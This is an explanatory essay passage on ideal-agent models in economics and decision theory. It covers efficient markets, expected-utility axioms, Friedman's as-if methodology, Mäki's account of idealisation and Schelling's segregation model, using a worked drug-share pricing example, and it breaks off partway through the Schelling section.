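# Ideal agents in economic and decision models: what they assert and how their conclusions transfer to real people and AI systems

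## What an ideal-agent model is

An ideal agent exists only in models and lacks some limit that every real agent has. It may know every available fact that bears on its choice, compute without error or delay, or hold preferences that never conflict. Economists use ideal agents to study prices and markets, decision theorists use them to study rational choice, and some AI researchers use them to reason about what advanced systems will do. Anyone who applies a result about ideal agents to people, firms or machines needs a further claim connecting the model to them, and much of the argument over these models concerns that claim.

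Ideal-agent models developed slowly. According to Thoma's *Decision Theory*, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed in the eighteenth century that a gambler should maximise average "utility", a measure of how much an outcome matters to the chooser, rather than average money. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight assumed that his "economic man" had perfect information. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied axioms for choice among gambles. Building models became a widely recognised way of doing economics only after the 1950s, according to Morgan and Knuuttila's *Models and Modelling in Economics* (2008).

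### A share, a drug and a piece of news

Suppose a company's only asset is a drug under review. A share pays 100 if the regulator approves the drug and 0 if not. The traders are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. Each learns every relevant fact as soon as it is available, at no cost. They agree on what the facts imply and pay no commission or interest.

At first the chance of approval is 50%, so every trader values the share at 50 and the price is 50. Then the company publishes a good trial result, which raises the chance to 80%. The share is now worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Every trader learns of the result at the same moment, so nobody will sell for less than 80 or pay more. The price therefore goes from 50 to 80 before anyone can buy at 50 after the news.

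The existing holders gained 30 by luck, since the trial could have gone badly. If good and bad results were equally likely, and a bad one would have cut the chance of approval to 20%, the price was equally likely to move to 80 or 20. The average of those is 50, which is what the share cost before the result. Nobody can expect to profit by trading on public news.

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, defined an efficient market in general terms as one where prices "fully reflect" all available information. In such a market, no trading rule based on that information has an expected return above the equilibrium return. He named three conditions that together are sufficient for efficiency: trading costs nothing, all information is free to everyone, and everyone agrees on what it implies for prices.

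The price can jump to 80 without any trade, which does not fit easily with the usual account of how news gets into a price. In that account, described in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, competitive traders buy on a signal that the price does not yet reflect, and their buying pushes the price up. Those traders make money, if only briefly, whereas instantly informed traders cannot, because no one will sell to them. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, makes this complaint about a related family of models, arguing that modellers do not supply a theory of how prices form because they no longer need one once every agent can calculate the equilibrium price.

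### Assumptions, result and bridging claim

The assumptions describe a model world, an imagined situation in which they all hold. The result is what follows in that world, in this case that the price moves from 50 to 80 and nobody profits from the news. A bridging claim applies the result to a target, the real agents or system that someone wants to learn about. One such claim would be that, ten minutes after a regulator's announcement, the shares of listed drug companies trade within a few per cent of the model's price.

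The derivation uses arithmetic to show that if every trader is like this, the price is 80. This would be true even if there were no traders, and it doesn't show whether any real trader has read the trial result. If the price in a real market took three days to climb to 80, that would refute the bridging claim but not the derivation.

Real markets sometimes behave differently. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*, by Huberman and Regev, describes what happened to shares in EntreMed after a Sunday *New York Times* article about possible cancer drugs. The shares had closed on Friday at about $12. They opened on Monday at $85, closed that day near $52, and closed above $30 in the three following weeks. *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported the same research more than five months earlier, so in the model the article would not have moved the price. One episode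 cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a bridging claim covering every share on every day would be false.

Milton Friedman made much the same division in 1953, in a passage that Morgan and Knuuttila quote. He treats a hypothesis as an abstract model plus rules that specify which phenomena the model adequately represents and which observable thing corresponds to each of its variables. Economists often leave these rules informal, using a story to connect the model to some familiar event without measuring anything. Fama was more careful and pointed out that saying prices "fully reflect" available information has no testable implications until someone specifies how prices form. He called the efficient-markets hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true, but he judged that it stood up well to the data.

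An idealisation is an assumption, such as zero commission, that the modeller knows to be false of the target and makes on purpose. De-idealisation means replacing it with something closer to the truth and working out the result again. If buyer and seller each pay a commission of 1, buying makes sense only below 79 and selling only above 81, so the good news takes the price to somewhere between 79 and 81. This correction is easy and changes the result only slightly, but in other cases it is unclear what a correction would be. Morgan and Knuuttila cite Anna Alexandrova's puzzle about auction models in which bidders draw their valuations from a continuous probability distribution. The assumption makes the mathematics work, but nobody can say what it would mean for a human bidder's beliefs to be more realistically discrete.

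### Five idealisations that travel together

The phrase "perfectly rational" usually covers several assumptions at once. An agent can meet one of them and fail the next.

An ideal-agent model first assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent can meet this condition however wrong its beliefs are. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address. The drone will set the pizza down in traffic, even though its preferences may be consistent. Likewise, a trader who puts the chance of approval at 20% after the good trial result, and so sells at 50, may have preferences as consistent as anyone else's in the market.

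That trader lacks correct probabilities, but what "correct" means depends on what the probabilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists three readings: the agent's own degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The trader's 20% is accurate as a report of what the trader believes, but mistaken as a report of what the trial result warrants.

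Full information is a separate assumption, because an agent can judge its evidence perfectly and still have very little of it. It also comes in degrees. The traders in the share example have every *available* fact, but they do not know what the regulator will decide; an agent who knew that would value the share at 100 or at nothing. The condition that information comes "at no cost" also matters. Suppose that reading the trial result costs a trader 2 per share. If the price reaches 80 before the reader can buy, the 2 is lost, so nobody reads the result and the price does not move. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, concluded that a market cannot always be free of profit opportunities when finding and removing them is costly. In the model they offered instead, prices only partly reflect what informed traders know, which leaves those traders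 some reward for getting the information.

Ideal-agent models also assume unlimited computation, so the agent has worked out everything that follows from the facts it has. Real people have not. Schwarz, in *Bounded Rationality*, imagines an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simpler facts that most people already accept, yet hardly anyone could win the money. Two ideal agents playing chess would agree to a draw at once, or one of them would resign before the first move. An ideal agent would also need enormous storage, since having unrestricted opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions means keeping track of 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion. By contrast, an agent who already knew *everything* would have nothing left to compute, and Knight later likened such an economic man to a slot machine.

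The last of the five assumptions is common knowledge that everyone is ideal: everyone is, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It matters most when traders hold private information. Suppose a trader with a secret tip about the drug offers to buy at 60. A holder who thinks the buyer is rational will take the offer as a sign of good news and refuse. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general result of this kind. If risk-averse traders with rational expectations start from an allocation that no trade could improve for everyone, new private information will never lead them to agree on a trade. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, showed that arbitrarily large volumes of trade become possible if traders are only very confident that the others are rational, very confident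 that the others are confident of this, and so on. The public-news example also depends slightly on common knowledge, since a trader who values the share at 80 would still pay 85 for it if an irrational buyer seemed likely to pay 90 tomorrow.

### Expected utility and its axioms

Most ideal agents in this literature choose by expected utility, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an act A that leads to outcome O₁ in state S₁, O₂ in state S₂ and so on up to m states:

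EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

Thoma works through the choice between a year on a boat and a year at home. The boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. Living on it has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and staying at home has utility 100 either way. The boat's expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for staying at home.

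For the risk-neutral traders in the share example, utility is money. Buying at 70 after the news brings an average gain of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, and buying at 80 brings an average gain of 0. But expected utility requires neutrality about utility, not about money, as Stefánsson stresses in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Suppose a trader owns 100 and has utility equal to the square root of wealth, so that each extra unit of money matters less than the one before. Keeping the 100 gives a utility of 10. Buying a share at 80 leaves the trader with either 120 or 20, for an expected utility of about 9.66. This trader will pay no more than about 74, and a market of such traders need not settle at 80. Risk neutrality is therefore a separate idealisation from the five above.

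Why should an agent's choices fit the formula at all? Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences among lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities for each outcome, and required four things of them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
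- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

Stefánsson adds a fifth axiom, which textbooks often leave unstated: only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, not the number of steps it takes to reach them. Continuity looks too strong to people who say that no chance of winning £10 is worth a risk of death, though the same people will cross a street, at some risk of death, to pick up a £10 note. Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. Many prefer £2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500, yet prefer a 33% chance of £2,500 to a 34% chance of £2,400. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 66% chance of nothing, so switching violates the axiom. Some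 writers defend axioms such as transitivity by arguing that an agent who violates them would accept a series of trades that add up to a sure loss.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so au + b represents the same preferences whenever a is above 0. Comparisons of utility *differences* are therefore meaningful. If someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit, and is indifferent between a banana and a 75% chance of an apple (with citrus otherwise), the banana's utility is three quarters of the way up from citrus to apple. Calling an apple "twice as good" as a banana is meaningless here, because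 moving the zero point changes the ratio.

The theorem gives no reason to think that any actual person satisfies the axioms. It takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given, so it cannot show that they are right, and it leaves open what the agent wants. An agent who satisfies the axioms behaves *as if* maximising expected utility, a phrase that covers several different claims, but need not have a utility function in mind. The agent may conform to the formula by habit or rule of thumb, and Schwarz notes that stopping to calculate is usually the worse option when calculation takes time or effort. Even the function that the theorem delivers may not match anything in the agent's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions that another mathematical description of the same preferences may fit the agent's psychology better, though it treats the expected-utility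 reading as the more natural inference.

Philosophers disagree about what utility is, and the answer affects whether "maximise expected utility" is useful advice. On what Thoma calls the realist view, utility is a psychological quantity such as strength of desire, so a person could follow the advice or ignore it. On the constructivist view, utility is only a convenient way of describing preferences. The advice is then redundant for people whose preferences satisfy the axioms, since they follow it just by acting on those preferences, and meaningless for everyone else, since they have no utility function to maximise. A constructivist has to recast it as advice to have preferences that satisfy the axioms.

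### One model, several uses

An analyst can use the share model to predict the price just after an announcement. The model can also help explain why people who trade on the morning's headlines do no better than people who ignore them. Someone else might use it as a standard and judge that whoever sold at 55 after the trial result made a mistake. It can also clarify a problem. A user can ask which assumption would have to be false for someone to profit from public news, and find that one answer is the assumption that information is free, without believing anything about actual markets.

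An ideal-agent model can succeed in one use and fail in another. A price that moves more slowly than the model predicts is evidence against its use as a forecast, but not against its use as a standard. Thoma points out that expected utility could be the right test of whether a choice was rational and still be a poor guide to choosing, if most people calculate badly and do better with simple rules.

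Even someone who only wants to predict must decide whom the prediction is about. Ross argues in *The Economic Agent* that the agent of postwar economics is a theoretical construction, a point to which economists attach a utility function, and that in practice they do not equate it with a person. On that view, 80 can be a claim about a market price, which a survey of confused traders would not refute. The macroeconomist Robert Lucas, whom Morgan and Knuuttila quote, held that a theory is a set of instructions for building an imitation of the real economy, not a set of claims about how it behaves. A decision theorist might say instead that 80 is the most a risk-neutral trader *ought* to pay, whatever traders do pay. All of them can accept the same arithmetic but disagree about what someone who uses it is claiming, and about whom.

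## The view that the model predicts real behaviour or isolates real causes

An economist who uses the share model to forecast a price is making a claim about a real market, although nobody in that market is instantly informed. According to Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist need claim only that prices will turn out as the model predicts. On a rival account, which grew out of replies to Friedman, the economist claims that some cause in the model also operates in the market, and the false assumptions stand in for claims that may be true. For example, "traders are instantly informed" might stand in for "slow news makes hardly any difference to this price".

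### Judging a model by its predictions

Friedman was defending the theory of the firm, in which a company expands production until the cost of making one more unit equals the income from selling it. Critics had asked managers how they made decisions and concluded from their answers that real companies don't do this. Friedman thought this method was about as useful as testing theories of longevity by asking eighty-year-olds why they had lived so long. He argued that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. Those predictions can also concern the past. For example, a hypothesis may imply that something happened in 1906, and a search of the records can then count for or against it.

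Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the best path of each ball, judges every angle accurately by eye and calculates very quickly. No player does this, but the predictions would still be good, because someone who could not get similar results some other way would not be an expert. Friedman said that companies likewise behave as if they knew their costs and demand exactly and maximised expected returns, and that companies which strayed far from this would not stay in business for long.

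Friedman also imagined a hypothesis that each leaf on a tree sits where it would if it were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free spot. It implies that leaves should be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so, or not at all, if the tree stands on the north side of a hill or something shades it from the south. Those predictions fit what people see, although leaves know no physics and cannot move about. The true explanation is that sunlight makes leaves grow. Friedman preferred that explanation because it belongs to a theory that covers more phenomena and has survived more tests, not because its assumptions are more realistic.

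These examples show that a false account of how something works can give true predictions. Friedman's critics could accept that and still call the theory of the firm *too* unrealistic, so he asked how anyone could tell. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would include the colour of each trader's eyes. Economists leave out eye colour and keep costs because costs make more difference to what businesses do, and they can learn this only by checking whether including each factor improves predictions. A critic who judges some assumptions worse than others is therefore already relying on predictions.

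The law of falling bodies also shows that the size of a departure from an assumption does not reveal the size of the error in the result. In a vacuum, a body falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. At sea level, where air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch, the formula gives very nearly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof but is wildly wrong for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air there is much thinner. By the formula, the ball would fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and be moving at 800 feet per second by then, but air resistance would noticeably slow a real ball.

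A user of the share model can say the same about the minutes real traders take to read a trial report. For Friedman, how much error is tolerable depends on how well rival theories do and how much effort greater accuracy would take. But he also held that a hypothesis has to specify where its formula works, and that its users have to revise this specification as they gain experience.

### What "as if" can mean

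Friedman's examples all have the form "A behaves as if it were B", but people use that form to make quite different claims. In *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims*, Lehtinen (2013) separates the claim about A's behaviour from the statement that A really is B, which he calls the attribution. The speaker does not assert the attribution. Lehtinen also distinguishes accurate assumptions, which describe the behaviour correctly, from realistic ones, which get its causes right.

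Sometimes the speaker knows that even the assumed behaviour is wrong but thinks this does not matter. A modeller may assume that people optimise only because the model needs some link between individuals and the market, while believing that other behaviour would lead to the same outcome. Someone using the share model might say that many traders pay too much or sell too cheaply but the price still ends up near 80. To support this, the speaker has to show that the result holds when the assumed behaviour changes.

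In other cases the speaker thinks the description is nearly right because the disturbances are small, as when a ball falls through air almost as it would in a vacuum. Disturbances can also be large but cancel out. Gas molecules collide constantly, but a gas at constant temperature still obeys Boyle's law (its pressure is inversely proportional to its volume) as if they never collided, because each collision that knocks a molecule off its path is balanced by one that puts another molecule on it. Here the truth of the attribution matters. The claim about the ball, for example, is more accurate when the air is thinner.

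The billiard player and the leaves are a different kind of case, because the attribution is plainly false and this doesn't affect the prediction. Lehtinen gives an example from his work on strategic voting, in which people abandon their favourite candidate to keep out a worse one. Voters in his model receive noisy numerical signals about everyone else's preferences and convert them into probabilities such as 0.267543, using a formula that takes four pages to derive. Real voters don't do this. But people who prefer the Right, then the Centre, do tend to switch to the Centre if the Right looks hopeless and they detest the Left, and Lehtinen argues that the model correctly captures these influences. If so, a model can correctly identify what influences people's choices even when they don't make the calculations it attributes to them.

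Finally, a speaker may use "as if" to avoid saying anything about minds. When the game theorist Ken Binmore writes that Eve chooses as though maximising expected utility, he means that her preferences satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem, whether or not she consciously pursues pleasure. She could even calculate expected utilities before every choice and still violate the axioms by making arithmetic mistakes.

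So the same evidence can refute one as-if claim but not another. Suppose a survey finds that traders never multiply 0.8 by 100 and that they take two days to read regulators' notices. The second finding counts against the claim that delays are small, but the first is compatible with an as-if claim of the kind Friedman made about billiards. Lehtinen points out that none of these claims explains *why* A behaves like B.

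### When conditions change

The main objection to judging models by their predictions alone arises from that missing explanation. A model's past success shows that it worked under the conditions in which it was tested. Economists often want to predict the effects of a new tax or law, and past success gives them little reason to trust the model there unless they know why it worked.

In his essay, Friedman expected that an economist could predict roughly how a permanent rise in the federal cigarette tax would affect shop prices by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, each selling an identical product and too small to influence its price. The same treatment would have poorly predicted the effects of price control during the Second World War. Costs must have risen, and perfect competitors who could not raise their prices would have produced less. The cigarette companies kept to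 the legal maximum price reasonably well but produced substantially more. Friedman's explanation was that each wanted to protect its market share and its brand's prestige, and that the excess-profits tax shifted much of the cost of doing so to the government.

He added that economists would doubtless have predicted this. If so, they would have done it by knowing something about the companies' motives, because they could not have inferred it from the model's success with taxes.

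The share model has the same problem. Suppose it has predicted prices well for ten years and the government now puts a heavy tax on every trade. The model's record would be the same whether it worked because a few fast traders competed to buy on good news or because dealers changed their quoted prices before anyone traded. The tax could drive out the fast traders and ruin the model in the first case, but it would matter much less in the second.

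Friedman's partial answer was that a hypothesis's success with one class of phenomena gives some confidence about another, and that how much depends on how closely related the two are. He also allowed that a hypothesis's assumptions can provide indirect evidence for it by showing how it resembles other hypotheses that have succeeded. But judging whether a tax on cigarettes is closely related to a ceiling on their price seems to require some view about causes.

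In 2012, the philosopher Julian Reiss defended instrumentalism, the view that models are instruments and need not describe the world. On his account, as summarised in *The Issue of De-Idealization in Economic Modeling* (Korth, 2025), instrumentalists think of science as filling a toolbox, and a falsehood can be a perfectly good tool. Reiss also compared models to maps, which simplify nearly everything and are accurate only about what their purpose requires. Realists, who think that a model teaches us about the world by resembling it, admit that no model resembles it completely, so they have to say which aspects they take to be true. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who says that the share model is "broadly right". Instrumentalism does less to answer the objection about new conditions, since someone applying a model to them still needs some idea of why it worked under the old ones.

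Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that two groups of critics of as-if modelling are wrong to claim that their own models describe real thinking. Behavioural economists often say that their models predict well because they describe what goes on in people's minds. Advocates of heuristics, or simple rules of thumb, reply that behavioural models are still unrealistic and that only heuristic models describe how people really think.

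Moscati's behavioural example is cumulative prospect theory, in which people replace the probabilities they face with distorted weights. If the weighting function squares probabilities, a 50% chance of a gain counts as 25%. If the theory described how people think, a person would know that the chance is 50%, know that 25% is a distortion of it, and use 25% anyway. They would then have to combine the weights in a formula that Moscati says even expert decision theorists find hard to work through.

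The rule of thumb he examines, the priority heuristic, looks much easier. The chooser first compares the worst outcomes and, if they differ by at least a tenth of the best outcome in either option, takes the option with the better one. Otherwise the chooser compares the chances of those worst outcomes and, if they differ by at least 10 percentage points, takes the option with the smaller chance. If neither difference is large enough, the chooser takes the option with the higher best outcome. The rule fits the choices that violate the independence axiom. Between £2,400 for certain and a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500, the worst outcomes are £2,400 and nothing, so the chooser takes the certain £2,400. Between a 34% chance of £2,400 and a 33% chance of £2,500, the worst outcomes are the same and their chances differ by only one point, so the chooser takes the chance of £2,500.

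But people are not supposed to use the rule when one option's expected value is at least twice the other's. To find out whether the short cut applies in the first pair, the chooser would have to work out that the gamble is worth about £2,426 on average and compare that with £2,400, which is the sort of calculation the short cut was meant to avoid.

People might do all this unconsciously. Moscati answers that only their choices could then support the theory, as with as-if models. That seems hasty, because an unconscious process may leave other evidence, such as how long a choice takes or which figures a person looks at first. His main point still holds for models that nobody has tested against such evidence. He concludes that as-if modelling is legitimate in decision theory as it now stands, and that a mechanism can be useful in an explanation without being real. If he is right, critics cannot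 dismiss expected utility just by pointing to a rival with realistic psychology. Behavioural and heuristic models would then share expected utility's difficulty in forecasting choices under new conditions, which his argument does not reduce.

### Rewriting a false assumption

Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman held his position because he did not distinguish three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption is that some factor has a negligible effect on what the theory is about. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies, and a heuristic assumption simplifies the theory's development. Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, revised this scheme and explained how one sentence can serve several of these purposes.

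Mäki's example is "the economy is closed", meaning that a country has no exports or imports. He reads this sentence as a description of the model world, since it would be false of Finland. The equations don't specify what the modeller wants to claim about Finland, so the modeller has to explain that in what Mäki calls a commentary. The claim might be that foreign trade has a negligible effect on Finnish inflation, which economists can investigate.

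"Traders are instantly informed" can be rewritten in the same way:

- Negligibility: the time and money that traders spend on getting informed affect the price too little to matter for the purpose in hand.
- Applicability: the model applies only to shares for which those effects are absent or negligible.
- Tractability: assuming instantly informed traders makes the price easier to work out.
- Early step: later versions of the model drop the assumption.

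To test the negligibility claim, an economist first has to choose a purpose, such as predicting to within 3% the price ten minutes after a regulator's announcement. They could then compare announcements that reach traders in seconds with announcements that take five minutes. If prices in both groups are equally close to their settled level after ten minutes, the delay is negligible for that purpose. But the same delay could ruin a dealer who has to quote a price in the next second. Mäki accepts that whether a factor is negligible depends partly on the world and partly on what someone wants to know. For example, with the same standard of accuracy, it is safer to ignore foreign trade in the United States than in Finland.

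When modellers find that a factor matters in some cases, they tend to claim that the model applies only to the others. For example, EntreMed's shares jumped on news that was more than five months old, so a defender might say that the model applies only to companies that many analysts follow. Evidence for this claim would be that the model works for those companies and fails for others. The defender has to specify in advance which feature separates the two groups, because anyone who can exclude each failure afterwards will never have to accept a counterexample. Mäki acknowledges that economists seldom state such claims explicitly or test them systematically, and rely largely on judgement.

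We can test whether an assumption makes a model tractable by doing the mathematics. If the model assumes that traders learn the news instantly, one line of arithmetic gives 80. Otherwise, the modeller has to decide who learns what and when, and what a trader who has missed the news will infer from a rising price. The assumption saves that work even if it is false of every real market.

The claim that an assumption is an early step, to be dropped in later work, is easy to check once someone has dropped it. Grossman and Stiglitz, for example, dropped the assumption that information is free by building a model in which traders pay for it. If nobody has dropped the assumption yet, the claim is a prediction that researchers will. Sometimes it is only a promise or a hope, which Mäki does not regard as straightforwardly true or false.

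Mäki holds that only negligibility and applicability can justify an idealisation, because only they depend on what the target is like. Tractability and early-step claims are about the practice of modelling, as are claims that an assumption makes for a good textbook chapter or that a certain journal expects it. These may all be true without giving anyone a reason to believe a result about a real share. The categories can overlap, since a modeller may adopt an assumption for convenience and later discover that the factor it removes is negligible, in which case there may be no reason to drop it.

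Like Friedman, Mäki asks whether an assumption is a good enough approximation for the purpose. But Mäki recognises two ways for a factor to be negligible. It may have little effect on the predicted number, which is the test Friedman would apply, or it may be irrelevant to the cause the modeller wants to understand, even if it changes the number a good deal.

### One cause at a time

That second sense of "negligible" leads to the idea of isolation. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, compares idealisations to the controls in a laboratory experiment. A chemist keeps a sample at a fixed temperature to see the effect of something else, and a modeller sets some factors to zero for the same reason. Mäki therefore thinks Friedman was wrong to compare the assumption that companies maximise profits with the assumption of a vacuum. The vacuum removes a disturbance,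 whereas profit-seeking is the force the economist wants to study, so its counterpart in physics is gravity.

One of the earliest clear cases is Johann Heinrich von Thünen's 1826 model of farming, the isolated state. He imagined a flat, uniformly fertile plain with one town at its centre and no rivers, farmed by perfectly informed people who make the most of their land. Suppose, with invented figures, that an acre of vegetables brings in 60 after growing expenses and costs 2 per mile to carry to town, while an acre of grain brings in 45 and costs 0.5 per mile. At d miles from town, vegetables earn more if 60 − 2d is greater than 45 − 0.5d, which is true within 10 miles. Beyond that, farmers grow grain out to 90 miles, where transport costs equal the whole return, so the crops form rings around the town.

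No real region looks like this. If a river halves the cost of transport for farms along its banks, vegetables pay better there wherever 60 − d is greater than 45 − 0.25d, so the vegetable ring bulges out to 20 miles near the water. Thünen knew his assumptions were false. He made them to isolate the effect of one factor that, in reality, always acts in conflict with others.

Mäki distinguishes two ways of using such a model. One is to explain what people observe partly by the cause that the model isolates, as distance from the town helps to explain why vegetables grow near it. The other is to treat the model as a benchmark and explain departures from it by what the modeller left out, such as the river that explains the bulge. The share model can serve either purpose. It can help to explain why a good trial result raises a share price, but for EntreMed it is more useful as a benchmark, because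 it directs attention to whatever a front-page article added to news that was already public.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's idea of a *capacity* makes the causal claim more exact. A capacity is a cause's stable power to contribute to an effect, which it keeps when other causes interfere. Gravity, for example, still pulls down on a feather that a gale is lifting. Someone who attributes a capacity to good news is therefore claiming that the news makes the price higher than it would otherwise have been. The price may still fall if something else pushes it down by more.

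This gives those who think the model isolates real causes a better answer about new conditions than a list of past successes. If good news has a stable capacity to raise prices, it should still raise them under a new tax. But a model cannot establish that the capacity is stable. Thünen's arithmetic shows what transport costs do on an empty plain, and only observation of real farms can show that they act in the same direction when soils and roads vary. Cartwright also argues, as Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) mention in *Deidealization*, that economic models are "overconstrained", because modellers construct the situation to get certain kinds of result. The result may then owe as much to the construction as to the cause it was meant to isolate.

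### Whether the false parts come off

Adding a river to Thünen's model removes one assumption, and the effect is easy to calculate. Knuuttila and Morgan argue that this is unusual and that philosophers have been too quick to treat de-idealisation as reversing idealisation. The factors a modeller left out may depend on one another, and many small ones may have a large combined effect. The mathematics also depends on some assumptions, so the model doesn't work without them.

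The share model shows how changing one assumption can involve another. Adding a commission of 1 was simple, but suppose instead that half the traders read the trial result at nine o'clock and the other half at ten past. A slow trader who is offered 60 at one minute past nine faces the same problem as the holder whose buyer had a secret tip. She gives up 20 if she sells, and if she refuses, the price may reach 80 before she reads the result. The effect of the delay depends on what traders believe about one another, which the modeller had not planned to change.

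Correcting an idealised model can be as hard conceptually as mathematically. A modeller who wanted to make Frank Knight's perfectly informed economic man less knowledgeable would have to decide which kind of ignorance to give him, because Knight distinguished risk, to which people can attach probabilities, from genuine uncertainty, to which they cannot. The modeller would also have to give this "slot machine", as Knight called him, the power to reason, which Knuuttila and Morgan regard as a considerable problem in artificial intelligence. Similarly, when economists extended the supply-and-demand model from goods to labour, they had to reinterpret people without jobs as choosing leisure, whether or not there were any vacancies. This introduced a new and contentious idea about unemployment rather than just restoring detail to the old model.

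Rice (2018) goes further in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, arguing that many successful models misrepresent their targets so thoroughly that nobody can separate the true parts that explain from the false parts that do no harm. For example, physicists study fluids with a model in which point particles move in one of six directions along a hexagonal grid and turn by 60 degrees when they collide. Real fluids aren't made of particles like these, yet the model reproduces much of how they flow. Explanations of phase transitions, such as a liquid turning into a gas, often assume infinitely many particles because the mathematics gives no sharp transition for a finite number.

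Rice's biological example concerns eiders, sea ducks that dive for mussels in the Arctic winter. Diving yields the most energy in the middle of the foraging cycle, when the current is slack, but the ducks often dive most at the beginning and end. Biologists modelled a tidal cycle of 372 minutes, in each of which a duck could rest on the water, dive, or climb out onto the ice, and calculated which sequence would bring in the most energy. The version of the model that combined the tide, the energy yield of diving and the time needed for digestion fitted the observed pattern best. Models of this type assume an infinite population, offspring that exactly resemble their parents and selection pressures that never change, in order to present the pattern as a product of natural selection. Rice objects that these assumptions are false of natural selection itself, the cause the model was supposed to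 isolate.

Idealisations are difficult to remove, but Mäki offers the isolationist reply that a model of one cause can keep them. Restoring detail is one way of getting closer to the truth, but a model can also be true of a single mechanism while leaving everything else out. A modeller can check such a model without restoring all the omitted detail, by replacing a doubtful assumption with a different false one and seeing whether the result survives. For example, if farmers with patchy information still grow vegetables near the town, the assumption of perfect information was not producing the rings.

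The isolationist can best reply to Rice by claiming only that the timing of real dives depends on digestion and the tide in roughly the way it does in the duck model. This doesn't require every line describing natural selection in the model to be accurate. Rice agrees that models of this kind provide such information, and he explains it by *universality*, which means that systems made of very different parts can show the same large-scale behaviour. The two sides then agree about what biologists have learned from the ducks, and disagree mainly about whether to call the model partly true.

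This reply requires the isolationist to give up the claim that the process inside the model is the one at work in the target. In the share model, the price can jump to 80 without the buying that, in the usual account, makes real prices reflect news. The claim that the model isolates the process by which prices come to reflect news is therefore hard to defend. It is safer to say that the model isolates how the price depends on the chance of approval.

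### What the price of 80 asserts

A follower of Friedman uses the share model to make claims only about prices, not traders, and might claim that shares will trade within, say, 3% of their expected payoff after announcements of a specified kind. Someone who follows Musgrave and Mäki also claims that slow and costly information has a negligible effect on those shares, or restricts the model to shares for which this is true. Someone who thinks in terms of capacities claims that raising the chance of approval from 50% to 80% adds 30 to whatever the price would otherwise have been.

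One of these claims can hold when another fails. Suppose that the price reaches 80 because a crowd has bought on a false rumour of a takeover, and hardly anyone has read the trial result. A follower of Friedman can count this as a successful prediction, but it does not support the other two claims, because the news did not cause the rise. Now suppose that everyone reads the result, but a large shareholder has to sell that morning to pay a debt, which takes 4 off the price, and the share trades at 76. The prediction has failed by 5%, but the claim about information may still be true, since slow news did not keep the price down. The claim about capacity may also be true, if the share would have traded at 46 without the news. To find that out, an economist would need a comparison, such as other shares that the same holder sold that morning.

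## The view that the model describes only a hypothetical world

An economist can also treat the price of 80 as a fact only about an invented market. Any claim about real shares is then a separate inference, which can fail even if the model contains no mistake. Sugden (2000) defended a view of this kind in *Credible Worlds*. He argued that modellers construct an imaginary world and then reason from it to ours, rather than creating the model world by removing complications from the real one.

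### Schelling's coins

One of Sugden's main examples is a model of racial segregation from a 1978 book by Thomas Schelling. Schelling doubted that most Americans wanted to live in areas as sharply divided as theirs. He suspected that people who merely disliked being heavily outnumbered by neighbours of the other colour could produce the same division without intending it.

To show how, he asked readers to scatter dimes and pennies over an eight-by-eight grid, leaving some squares empty. A coin's neighbours are the coins on the surrounding squares, including diagonals. Suppose a coin is content if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The reader moves a discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and repeats this until every coin is content.

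One move tends to cause others. A dime with three dimes among its eight neighbours stays put, because three eighths is more than a third. If one of those dimes leaves, the first has two among seven, which is less than a third, so it moves too. Its arrival elsewhere can then make a penny move, for example one that had two pennies among six neighbours and now has two among seven. The dimes and pennies usually end up in separate blocks, and Sugden got the same result when he repeated the exercise on a computer.

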